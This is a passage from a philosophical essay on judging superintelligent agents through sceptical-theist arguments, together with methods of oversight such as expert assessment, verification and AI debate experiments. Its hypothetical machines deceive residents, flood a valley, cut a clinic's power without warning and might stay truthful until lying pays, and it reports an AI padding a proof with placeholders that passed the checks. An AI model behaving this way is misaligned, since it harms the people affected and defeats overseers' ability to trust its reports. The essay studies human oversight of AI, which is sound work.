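| 5% | 51% | 90% |

If a critic is very bad at detecting justifications, failing to find one should barely change her confidence that an act was unjustified. This helps the defender of a superior agent less than he may expect. Suppose the agent burned down an occupied house, and the critic had good grounds to be 90 per cent sure that this was unjustified, perhaps because people who do such things hardly ever have a justification. She can stay at 90 per cent. The defender can object that she got this figure from human arsonists. He may be right, but he then has to argue about what to expect of this agent, and her inability to see its reasons doesn't settle that.

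Justin McBrayer objected that Wykstra's rule would forbid ordinary induction. A parent whose child has slept through every nap time for three months can reasonably conclude that he is asleep today, even though she would have the same evidence if he were awake. Wykstra and Perrine defend the rule against McBrayer's main counterexample in *Foundations of skeptical theism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism*, they restate the rule to require that the chance of having the evidence if the belief were false be below one half. The critic who detects 90 per cent of justifications meets this condition because she would miss a real one only 10 per cent of the time, while the critic who detects 5 per cent fails it because she would miss one 95 per cent of the time.

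The second critic might make up for her low chance of detecting any one justification by examining many acts. Suppose that a superintelligence has done fifty terrible things, and that it had a justification either for all of them or for none. If she has an independent 5 per cent chance of detecting each justification, she has a 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, chance of missing all fifty. If she starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely, finding no justifications would make her about 93 per cent sure that there were none.

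This works only if the fifty chances are independent. Perrine and Wykstra deny that they are independent in God's case. If God's reasons are usually of a kind that people can't see, whatever makes someone miss one will probably make them miss the next. Perrine and Wykstra compare this to watching sunrises. The first sunrise refutes the idea that the earth circles the sun with one side always facing it, but the next thousand don't count against the idea that the earth spins as it circles the sun. Similarly, the critic can become fairly sure that the superintelligence doesn't have fifty discoverable justifications, but not that it lacks fifty undiscoverable ones.

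Michael Bergmann's version of sceptical theism, from 2001, holds that people have no good reason to think the possible goods they know of are representative of all possible goods. It holds the same about possible evils, and about the connections between possible goods and the evils that someone might have to permit to get them. Bergmann thinks we are like a gardener who has grown only one kind of chilli and shouldn't draw conclusions about chillies in general. He doesn't claim that our sample is misleading.

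Bergmann's claim that there may be evils unknown to humans is a problem for anyone defending a superior agent, because it means that an act that looks kind may be terrible. The rescue of the ants could have been such an act. Someone who withholds blame on Bergmann's grounds should therefore be equally reluctant to praise the agent.

### What silence shows

Rowe had a good reply to the comparison with parents. Loving parents who let a surgeon hurt their child will stay and comfort her, even if she is too young to understand the operation. God also lacks a chess champion's motive for hiding his plans, because, as Rowe put it, God "isn't playing chess with our lives". Understanding the reason would make the suffering easier to bear, so a loving God would probably explain it or at least offer reassurance.

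The critic can also learn of a justification from the agent. If she would discover one herself only 5 per cent of the time, but an agent that had one would tell her 80 per cent of the time, she would miss a real justification only 19 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.2). If the agent stays silent and she finds nothing, her confidence that it has no justification rises from 50 per cent to about 84 per cent.

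This assumes that an agent without a justification would stay silent. If it would invent a convincing one 80 per cent of the time, its silence gives her no evidence and the figure falls back to 51 per cent. So silence is most informative when the agent normally explains itself and doesn't invent justifications.

Bergmann replies to Rowe that God's silence might also serve some good that nobody knows of. It might, but the same reply could be given whatever God did, so anyone who relies on it can no longer treat an explanation or a word of comfort from God as a sign of goodness.

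### Would the same doubt stop people from helping?

Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy argued in 2003 that this kind of doubt would paralyse ordinary moral judgement. If a hiker finds the fawn and could easily pull it clear, we ordinarily think she should. But if she believes that God exists and has a justification for every evil he permits, she should apparently conclude that the fawn's suffering serves some purpose and walk on.

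Some sceptical theists answer that God has commanded people to relieve suffering, but this helps only if people know what God has commanded. Others, such as David Anderson, say that the good may depend on God not stepping in rather than on the suffering itself. For example, a parent may leave a child to manage her own homework so that she learns responsibility, even though the bad mark that follows is of no use to anyone.

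Daniel Howard-Snyder has a more general reply. If what people ought to do depends on all the consequences of their acts, then no one knows what they ought to do, whatever they believe about God. If it depends on facts that they can usually discover, hidden goods don't affect it.

Not knowing what a rescue might lead to gives the hiker no reason to leave the fawn, because the unknown effects could as easily be good as bad. But she might have a reason to leave it if she is sure that God has a justification for whatever he allows.

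Suppose a superintelligence has locked people in a burning theatre, and a stagehand has a key. If he thinks only that the machine may have a reason he can't imagine, he should open the doors. He would need strong evidence that it locks people in burning buildings for good reasons before he had cause to hesitate. Some sceptical theists say that people may know enough about good and evil to work out human duties but not God's. The philosopher Sharon Street doubts that this distinction helps as much as they hope. If it does help, the stagehand can be sure that he should unlock the doors but much less sure that the machine was wrong to lock them.

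### Mill and the word "good"

If an agent may have hidden reasons for doing anything, it may have them for lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of sceptical theism argue that its supporters can't rule out that God is deceiving them. One reply is that people can know about trees and tables without first ruling out deception. This reply helps less with knowledge of the afterlife, which believers often say comes only from what God has told them. Similarly, when a superintelligence tells people that it has an excellent reason they couldn't understand, its claim is their only evidence that the reason exists.

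John Stuart Mill noticed this difficulty in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865) when he criticized the theologian Henry Mansel, who held that humans' finite goodness can't be the full model for God's infinite goodness. Mill answered that infinite goodness must still be goodness. He would call no being good that lacked the quality he meant when he called a person good, and if such a being could send him to hell for refusing, "to hell I will go". He added that people who don't believe God is truthful in the human sense have no reason to trust what God reveals.

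Mill's argument works well against someone who defends the agent by saying that it has its own kind of goodness, unlike ours. Calling the agent good in this sense can't reassure anyone, because nobody knows whether a being with that kind of goodness would, for example, burn down theatres.

The argument is weaker against sceptical theism. A sceptical theist can use "good" exactly as Mill does and say that God, like a parent at the hospital, is good in the ordinary way but knows more. But then the ordinary evidence of goodness applies to God too. A parent who never visits, never explains and lets the child suffer for years looks like a bad parent, and the sceptical theist has to admit that God at least looks bad in the same way.

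### From God to a superintelligence

Sceptical theists defend a being that is perfectly good by definition. If it exists and permits something terrible, it has a justification, whether or not anyone can find it. Someone with strong independent grounds for believing in God can therefore start out nearly certain that the justification exists. If she thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that there is no justification, and a 5 per cent chance that she would find one if it existed, then failing to find one raises the first chance to only 1.05 per cent.

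Defining a superintelligence as good does not make it good. Its critics are trying to find out, among other things, whether it is good, and the harm it does is some of their evidence. A defender who explains away that harm by assuming the superintelligence is good is arguing in a circle.

A machine with limited power could have justifications for causing harm that Rowe's God could not. Because Rowe's God is all-powerful, only a good that logically requires the fawn's suffering could justify it. A limited agent might also be justified by practical constraints, such as physical obstacles, budgets and deadlines. For example, firefighters sometimes burn a strip of woodland to stop a larger fire, but they would not have that justification if they could simply put the fire out.

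### Faggella's sea snail

Faggella had compared humans facing a future machine's morality to sea snails facing ours, and he returned to the point in a comment on Aaronson's post about their interview. He wrote that minds thousands of times beyond ours might have many ways of dealing with friends, allies and enemies that we couldn't understand at all. He suspected that the Golden Rule, Aaronson's candidate for a universal moral truth, was mostly "a mammalian thing". He hoped Aaronson was right but wasn't very optimistic.

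Aaronson said he had never expressed confidence in moral realism. He wanted only to keep open the possibility that some moral commitments would seem as obvious to aliens or superintelligences as they do to us. He thought some of morality plausibly extends to mammals that care for their young and can support or betray their allies, but he had trouble extending moral agency to sea snails.

That last remark points to a weakness in Faggella's comparison. As far as anyone knows, a sea snail has no moral ideas at all, so it can't ask whether the person who puts it in a bucket is treating it fairly. Humans can ask this about a machine, even if they sometimes get the answer wrong. Faggella would need to show that a superior mind's morality would be as far out of reach for humans, who already have moral ideas, as human morality is for a snail.

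Aaronson's comparison of the Golden Rule with the fact that 5 is prime is more compatible with Faggella's position than it seems. 5 is prime among the ordinary whole numbers, but not among the Gaussian integers, a larger system that includes *i*, the square root of −1. In that system, 5 equals (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), so it isn't prime. In the same way, a superior mind might find considerations that limit the Golden Rule, while the rule still holds in the dealings that people are used to. Faggella could then ask whether it also holds between humans and superintelligences.

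Aaronson refused to judge values he couldn't understand. More broadly, he would find it hard to have any preferences about the future if the morality of humanity's descendants turned out to be utterly alien. He would just want to enjoy life while he could.

The refusal is sensible when it comes to judging the values themselves, just as someone who can't read a legal code shouldn't call it unjust. But suppose one of these descendants promised to look after Aaronson's house while he was on holiday, and sold it instead. He would understand quite well what it had done to him, though he might not understand why. He should therefore be careful about the final verdict, but he could still say that the act needs a justification.

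### Reasoning that nobody can follow

Tony Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of legitimate government assume a rough similarity, which he calls cognitive comparability, between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. He asks whether a superintelligence could have the right to govern, not whether humans can blame it, but he makes a distinction that is useful for both questions.

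Rost calls reasoning opaque when people lack access to it or the tools to interpret it. His example is COMPAS, a program that courts in Wisconsin used to help with sentencing. Its developer kept its workings secret, but it was a simple statistical model that a person could have understood. Better tools or a court order might make opaque reasoning understandable. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access and better tools.

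Rost expects that humans usually won't be able to understand a superintelligence's reasoning, because the superintelligence would lose its advantage if it had to think in ways humans can follow. That may be true of how it reaches a decision, but the justification for a decision can be much simpler than the search that led to it. A chess program may examine millions of positions before choosing a move, yet the justification may be that the move wins a queen, which a beginner can understand. Some justifications would no doubt be too complicated for any human, but that doesn't mean most would be.

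Rost also warns that several checks on an agent may fail together. With a central bank, one check can work without another. Legislators can hold even a secretive bank to account because they can judge its performance for themselves and replace its leaders. If overseers can't judge a superintelligence's performance, then publishing its reasoning, questioning it and penalising it all become less useful at once. A moral critic who finds that the machine's stated reasons and its record both look fine has a similar problem, because she may have misunderstood both in the same way.

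A defender who says that nobody can understand the agent's reasons may weaken the case for condemning it, but he also weakens the case for obeying it. Rost counts incomprehensible reasons against the agent's right to govern, even if it means well.

### Which verdicts survive

Suppose a superintelligence promised the people of a valley in the spring that it would leave their homes alone, although it had already ordered the concrete for a dam. In the autumn it gave them a week to leave, then flooded the valley. It has refused to say why.

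The critic's weakest claim would be that the dam will do more harm than good over the next two hundred years, because that depends on droughts, wars and inventions that she can't foresee and the machine perhaps can. Bergmann accepts that his view undermines some judgements of overall value, and other sceptical theists add that nobody knows all the consequences of any act anyway. If a critic's case depends entirely on remote consequences, she should claim little more than that the losses she can see are large.

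She can judge the promise much better. She can compare the date on the order for concrete with the date of the promise, and she knows that four thousand people relied on what the machine told them. Most of what makes this wrong is how the machine dealt with the residents, so hidden facts matter less. Sceptical theists can agree with her up to a point, because their doubts are compatible with believing that agents have a duty to keep promises unless something outweighs it.

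But something might outweigh it. Most people would lie to a murderer who asked where his victim was hiding, and the machine may have had an equally good reason. Judging by something other than consequences doesn't entirely remove the problem either, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a perfectly virtuous person would presumably not ignore important outcomes. In *Sceptical theism*, McBrayer (2015) records the opposite complaint, that sceptical theism wrongly implies a consequentialist view of ethics. If some ways of treating people are wrong however much good they do, then no hidden good could justify them. The usual example is torturing a child. Philosophers disagree about whether any prohibition is that strict, and few would say that the prohibition on breaking promises is.

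The critic can more safely conclude that the machine owes the residents an explanation and help with new homes. It owes them this even if it had a good reason for the dam, just as a doctor who misses lunch with a friend because she stopped to treat a man at the roadside has done the right thing but still owes her friend an explanation. If the machine had no good reason, it owes the residents at least as much, so the critic doesn't have to know whether it had one.

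We can therefore also criticise the machine for refusing to explain. That refusal could be justified too, as when the police keep quiet about an investigation. But even if the full reason is beyond human understanding, the machine could still tell the residents roughly what the dam is for and who benefits, or admit that it misled them, as a parent could with a four-year-old.

### Does greater ability leave fewer excuses?

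People often excuse harm by saying that they didn't know, had no alternative or acted under threat. Heisenberg had some of these excuses. A superintelligence would usually know more, have more alternatives and be harder to threaten, so it should have fewer excuses.

This thought also explains much of the difficulty with the fawn example. A forest ranger can say that he didn't know about the fire or was forty miles away, but an all-knowing and all-powerful God has neither excuse.

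Suppose the superintelligence needs electricity, and each way of producing it has an independent 10 per cent chance of sparing the valley. If it can think of five ways, the chance that none of them would spare the valley is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. If it can think of fifty, the chance falls to 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent, and its claim that it had no choice would be much less plausible.

The chances may not be independent, though. If the country has only one large river, fifty clever designs for a dam might all flood the same valley. The machine's general ability also doesn't guarantee that it could use that ability in this case. It might have had only ten minutes to decide, or its owners might have denied it the information it needed.

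Greater ability removes excuses, but it can also bring justifications. An agent that can foresee an epidemic may have to decide whether to close a port, a decision that someone who can't foresee it never faces. So a critic can't conclude that the agent did wrong just because it had no excuse.

The most serious objection is that the critic is now making claims about the agent's options, which she may understand no better than its reasons. If she can't tell whether flooding the valley served some hidden good, she may also be unable to tell whether there was a better way to achieve it. Someone who accepts Bergmann's doubts about how goods and evils are connected can't consistently drop them when they favour the agent.

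She can avoid this objection by relying on alternatives that an ordinary person could have taken. She doesn't need to know advanced engineering to see that the machine could have kept quiet in the spring instead of making a promise it didn't intend to keep. A county official could have kept quiet. If the machine says it couldn't, it needs to name something that stopped it but would not have stopped the official.

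## Checks that a less capable judge can use

A superintelligence that runs a city's power grid cuts power to a dialysis clinic, and three patients die. It says the whole grid would otherwise have failed and many more people would have died. The magistrate leading the inquiry can't reproduce its calculations, so she asks two other superintelligences. One confirms the first machine's account, and the other says the clinic could have kept its power.

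Courts face a milder version of this problem when two engineers disagree, and so do readers who depend on physicists to interpret Heisenberg's estimates at Farm Hall. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks whether a novice can have good reason to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. John Hardwig had called this kind of reliance blind. Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. He looks for such evidence in the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and track records, and in the opinions of other experts.

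### Choosing between superhuman experts

Much of what experts say is "esoteric" in Goldman's sense, meaning that a novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether it is true. The magistrate can still watch the machines argue. If one answers every objection and the other keeps failing to, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that well-coached witnesses can also look well informed, and the evidence is even weaker if both machines can answer anything fluently. But anyone can check some of their claims. If the second machine says the ice rink next to the clinic stayed lit all night, the magistrate can ask the skaters whether it did.

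Counting experts helps less than one might expect. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A novice who has already taken the guru's opinion into account learns nothing more from a thousand followers. Let *X* and *Y* stand for two experts' each believing a claim *H*. When both believe it, the novice should multiply her odds on *H* by

[*P*(*X* | *H*) / *P*(*X* | not *H*)] × [*P*(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / *P*(*Y* | *X* and not *H*)]

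If the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the second fraction equals 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence.

Suppose each of five machines is right about claims like this 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, each endorsement multiplies the odds by 4, so five endorsements turn even odds into 1,024 to 1. Five copies of the same machine give only 4 to 1, because they all make the same errors. Machines that different companies have trained on much the same text probably fall somewhere in between, and the magistrate may be unable to find out where.

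Credentials have the same weakness, because they show the agreement of whoever awarded them. A human board can't test a superintelligence on what no human understands, and a certificate from another superintelligence is one more opinion that may not be independent.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader who knows no pharmacology can still be wary of the second group. The magistrate can likewise ask who built each machine and what it stands to gain. If all three would lose power under stricter human supervision, she has a reason to be wary of them all, but this doesn't help her choose between them. A bias they all picked up in training would be worse,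 because comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

Track records work best when the experts are superhuman. In Goldman's example, most people can't work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something that others don't. Similarly, the magistrate can compare the grid machine's past demand forecasts with what the city actually used. A good forecasting record doesn't show that the machine is honest, though, because a cunning machine could be truthful for years until it had a reason to lie.

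People also need to see whether an adviser turned out to be right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an AI model that researchers had told to argue for the right answer always, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67 per cent of the time and the one that was always wrong 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, and the reliable one 38 per cent. Moral questions usually come without such feedback, so people in the city may never be able to check whether it was right to cut off the clinic.

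*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether these ways of assessing experts reliably give a novice a better-justified opinion, even when the experts are human. This doubt may be justified, but the magistrate can also use the machines for suggestions that she can check herself.

### Finding an answer and checking it

The number 8,051 is the product of two primes. Someone who tries dividing it by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, will fail 22 times before finding that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A cleverer person might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). A judge can check either person's answer with one multiplication, whether or not that person is honest.

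The gap between the work of finding factors and the work of checking them grows quickly with the size of the number. No published method can factor a well-chosen 600-digit number on ordinary computers in a reasonable time. But checking two proposed 300-digit factors takes only about 90,000 single-digit multiplications and many additions. At one multiplication a second, the multiplications would take 25 hours.

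Checking that something doesn't exist is usually harder than checking that it does. The number 8,053 is prime, and the obvious way to confirm this is to divide it by each of the 24 primes up to 89. The grid machine's defence, that there was no way to save the grid without cutting off the clinic, is a claim of this kind. If forty other large buildings could have lost power instead, there are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to choose among them, and the magistrate can't try them all.

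The rival machine only has to find one set of cuts that works. Suppose it proposes cutting off the ice rink, a department store and two car parks. The magistrate can add up how much power they were using that night and see whether it covers the shortfall. A human engineer should also check that the power lines could have carried the load, but nobody has to trust the rival.

Experts can sometimes check much harder work than this. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Park (2026) reports in *Automation Without Understanding* that nine mathematicians verified the argument and rewrote it so that other people could follow it, though no human had found it in eighty years.

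Automated checks can mislead people who don't understand them. Park describes an attempt to have a machine translate the same disproof into Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. The machine filled gaps in the mathematics with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing. He adds that even a valid proof may start from false premises or answer the wrong question.

Moral arguments are especially prone to this problem. The grid machine might argue that cutting off the clinic saved more people than it killed, that whatever saves more people than it kills is permissible, and that cutting it off was therefore permissible. The conclusion follows, but no calculation that everyone accepts could confirm the second premise.

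The magistrate can test that premise on other cases. For example, it would also let a surgeon kill a healthy visitor and give his organs to five patients, which most people think is wrong. The machine could accept this consequence, or add an exception for surgeons and face further counterexamples. Such tests are better at exposing bad defences than at confirming good ones, because a principle that has passed ten cases may fail the eleventh. Even if both premises are sound, the magistrate may have missed a consideration that nobody mentioned.

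### Letting the advocates argue

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed that people could supervise machines smarter than themselves by judging debates in which two machines argue for opposite answers. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

An early test with AI debaters came from Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they hadn't read. Two copies of a model that had the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations really came from the text. For comparison, some judges had no help, and others heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. The best debaters were versions of GPT-4-Turbo, which is now long out of date. The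 judges chose correctly this often:

| Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues found that selecting for more persuasive arguments made AI judges more accurate when they heard a debate, but less accurate when they heard only one adviser. A more persuasive adviser is also better at defending a wrong answer, but in a debate an equally skilled opponent can point out the errors.

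These judges had an easier task than the magistrate because they lacked only the story and could rely on the marked quotations. Without the quotations, as Khan and colleagues point out, a debater could make up another story in which its answer was correct. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied debates about disputed factual claims, in which debaters cited reference sources and judges could question the debaters.

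In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate without a hidden text. Their debaters argued about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners, and about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised human accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while a single adviser produced no improvement. The gain is statistically significant, but guessing would have given 50 per cent. When people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, their improvement was not statistically significant. Weighted voting among several people did better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results for AI judges were mixed, and debate made some of them less accurate.

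These results are less encouraging when the gap in ability is large. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 comparison of four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success rates fell in all four games as the gap grew.

Very weak judges may also do better with advisers who cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges gained 6.3 per cent on average when the advisers resolved their disagreements step by step instead of debating, while stronger judges did slightly worse. This would be risky for the magistrate, because advisers who share a bias could easily agree.

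All these experiments depend on an answer key. To run one on whether a machine may cut off a clinic's power, an experimenter would first have to decide the right answer herself, and would then be measuring how often the judges agreed with her. The results therefore give some reason to expect debate to help with the facts behind a moral verdict, such as whether the clinic had a working generator, but very little evidence on whether it would help people choose between moral principles. If both debaters overlook the same moral consideration, neither will raise it.

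### Can people recognise better moral reasoning?

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports the most relevant moral experiment. A chatbot asked each of 500 Americans how an AI should respond in one of three difficult situations, such as when a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks for advice. It turned each person's answers into a short description of what they thought mattered. GPT-4 then wrote stories about imaginary people who moved from one of these values to another, and participants said whether the character had become wiser.

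The researchers linked two values in a "moral graph" when most participants agreed that moving from one to the other was a gain in wisdom. For example, participants thought it wiser to help someone put her own view into words than to give her a bulleted list of other people's. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links, and 89 per cent of participants thought their own value's position in it was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligence could one day add values to such a graph and that humans could check the additions.

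The study shows that people can largely agree about which moral changes look like improvements, even when they start with opposed slogans. It doesn't show that they can detect a change for the worse when a clever author presents it as an improvement. The researchers asked GPT-4 to make the changes seem like plausible gains in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. A harder test would be to show half the participants a story in which somebody moves in the opposite direction. If they also thought that person had become wiser, they would be responding to how the story was told rather than to the moral change itself.

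In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion and colleagues, 2025), Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the advice in The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. These ratings measure readers' impressions, so they don't show that GPT-4o's advice was better, though it may have been. Advice can seem wise because it is patient, well organised and close to what the reader already believed.

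### Why a convincing explanation is weak proof

AI systems are also very good at persuading people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Jones and colleagues found that people followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. They found only limited evidence that advisers did better when arguing for the truth, and flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success.

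Suppose the magistrate starts out 50 per cent confident that the grid machine had a good justification. An honest agent with a good justification would convince her 95 per cent of the time. A human official without one might convince her 20 per cent of the time, so being convinced by a human should raise her confidence to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 per cent. If a superintelligence without one could convince her 80 per cent of the time, feeling just as convinced should raise her confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent.

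She can still learn from what the machine tells her, but only the parts she can check count as evidence. If it says that the ice rink was on a different power line, she can check this against a map of the network, and the result won't depend on how persuasive the machine is.

### A procedure for the magistrate

1. Start with facts that don't depend on the machine's word. The clinic's own meter shows when the power went off, and the nurses will remember whether anybody telephoned. If the machine keeps all the records, they are just more of its testimony.

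2. Before hearing the defence, write down what the machine seems to have done wrong and what evidence would show otherwise. Afterwards, the magistrate can see whether it produced that evidence or only made a good speech.

3. Break the defence into separate claims. She can check the simple factual ones herself and ask rival machines, preferably ones with opposed interests, for counterexamples that she or a human engineer can verify. She should try the moral principle on cases in which the grid machine has nothing at stake.

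4. Suspend the verdict on any point that still depends on something she can't check and the machine may well know. If she can't find out whether the grid would have failed, she shouldn't say that cutting off the clinic was wrong. She can still insist that a human approve the next cut, because a precaution needs less proof than a condemnation.

5. Condemn an act when the facts are clear, the principle it violates has survived testing, and none of the defences offered would justify it even if they were true. Suppose the machine decided on the cut two hours in advance, and the clinic had a generator that the staff could have started in ten minutes, but the machine didn't warn them. The danger to the grid may have been a reason to cut the power, but it was no reason to keep quiet. If the machine replies that a warning would have caused a panic, the magistrate can ask why it couldn't have telephoned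 one nurse. Without a good answer, she can conclude that failing to warn the clinic was wrong, even if she never finds out whether the cut was necessary. To blame the machine for it, she also needs reason to think that it is answerable.
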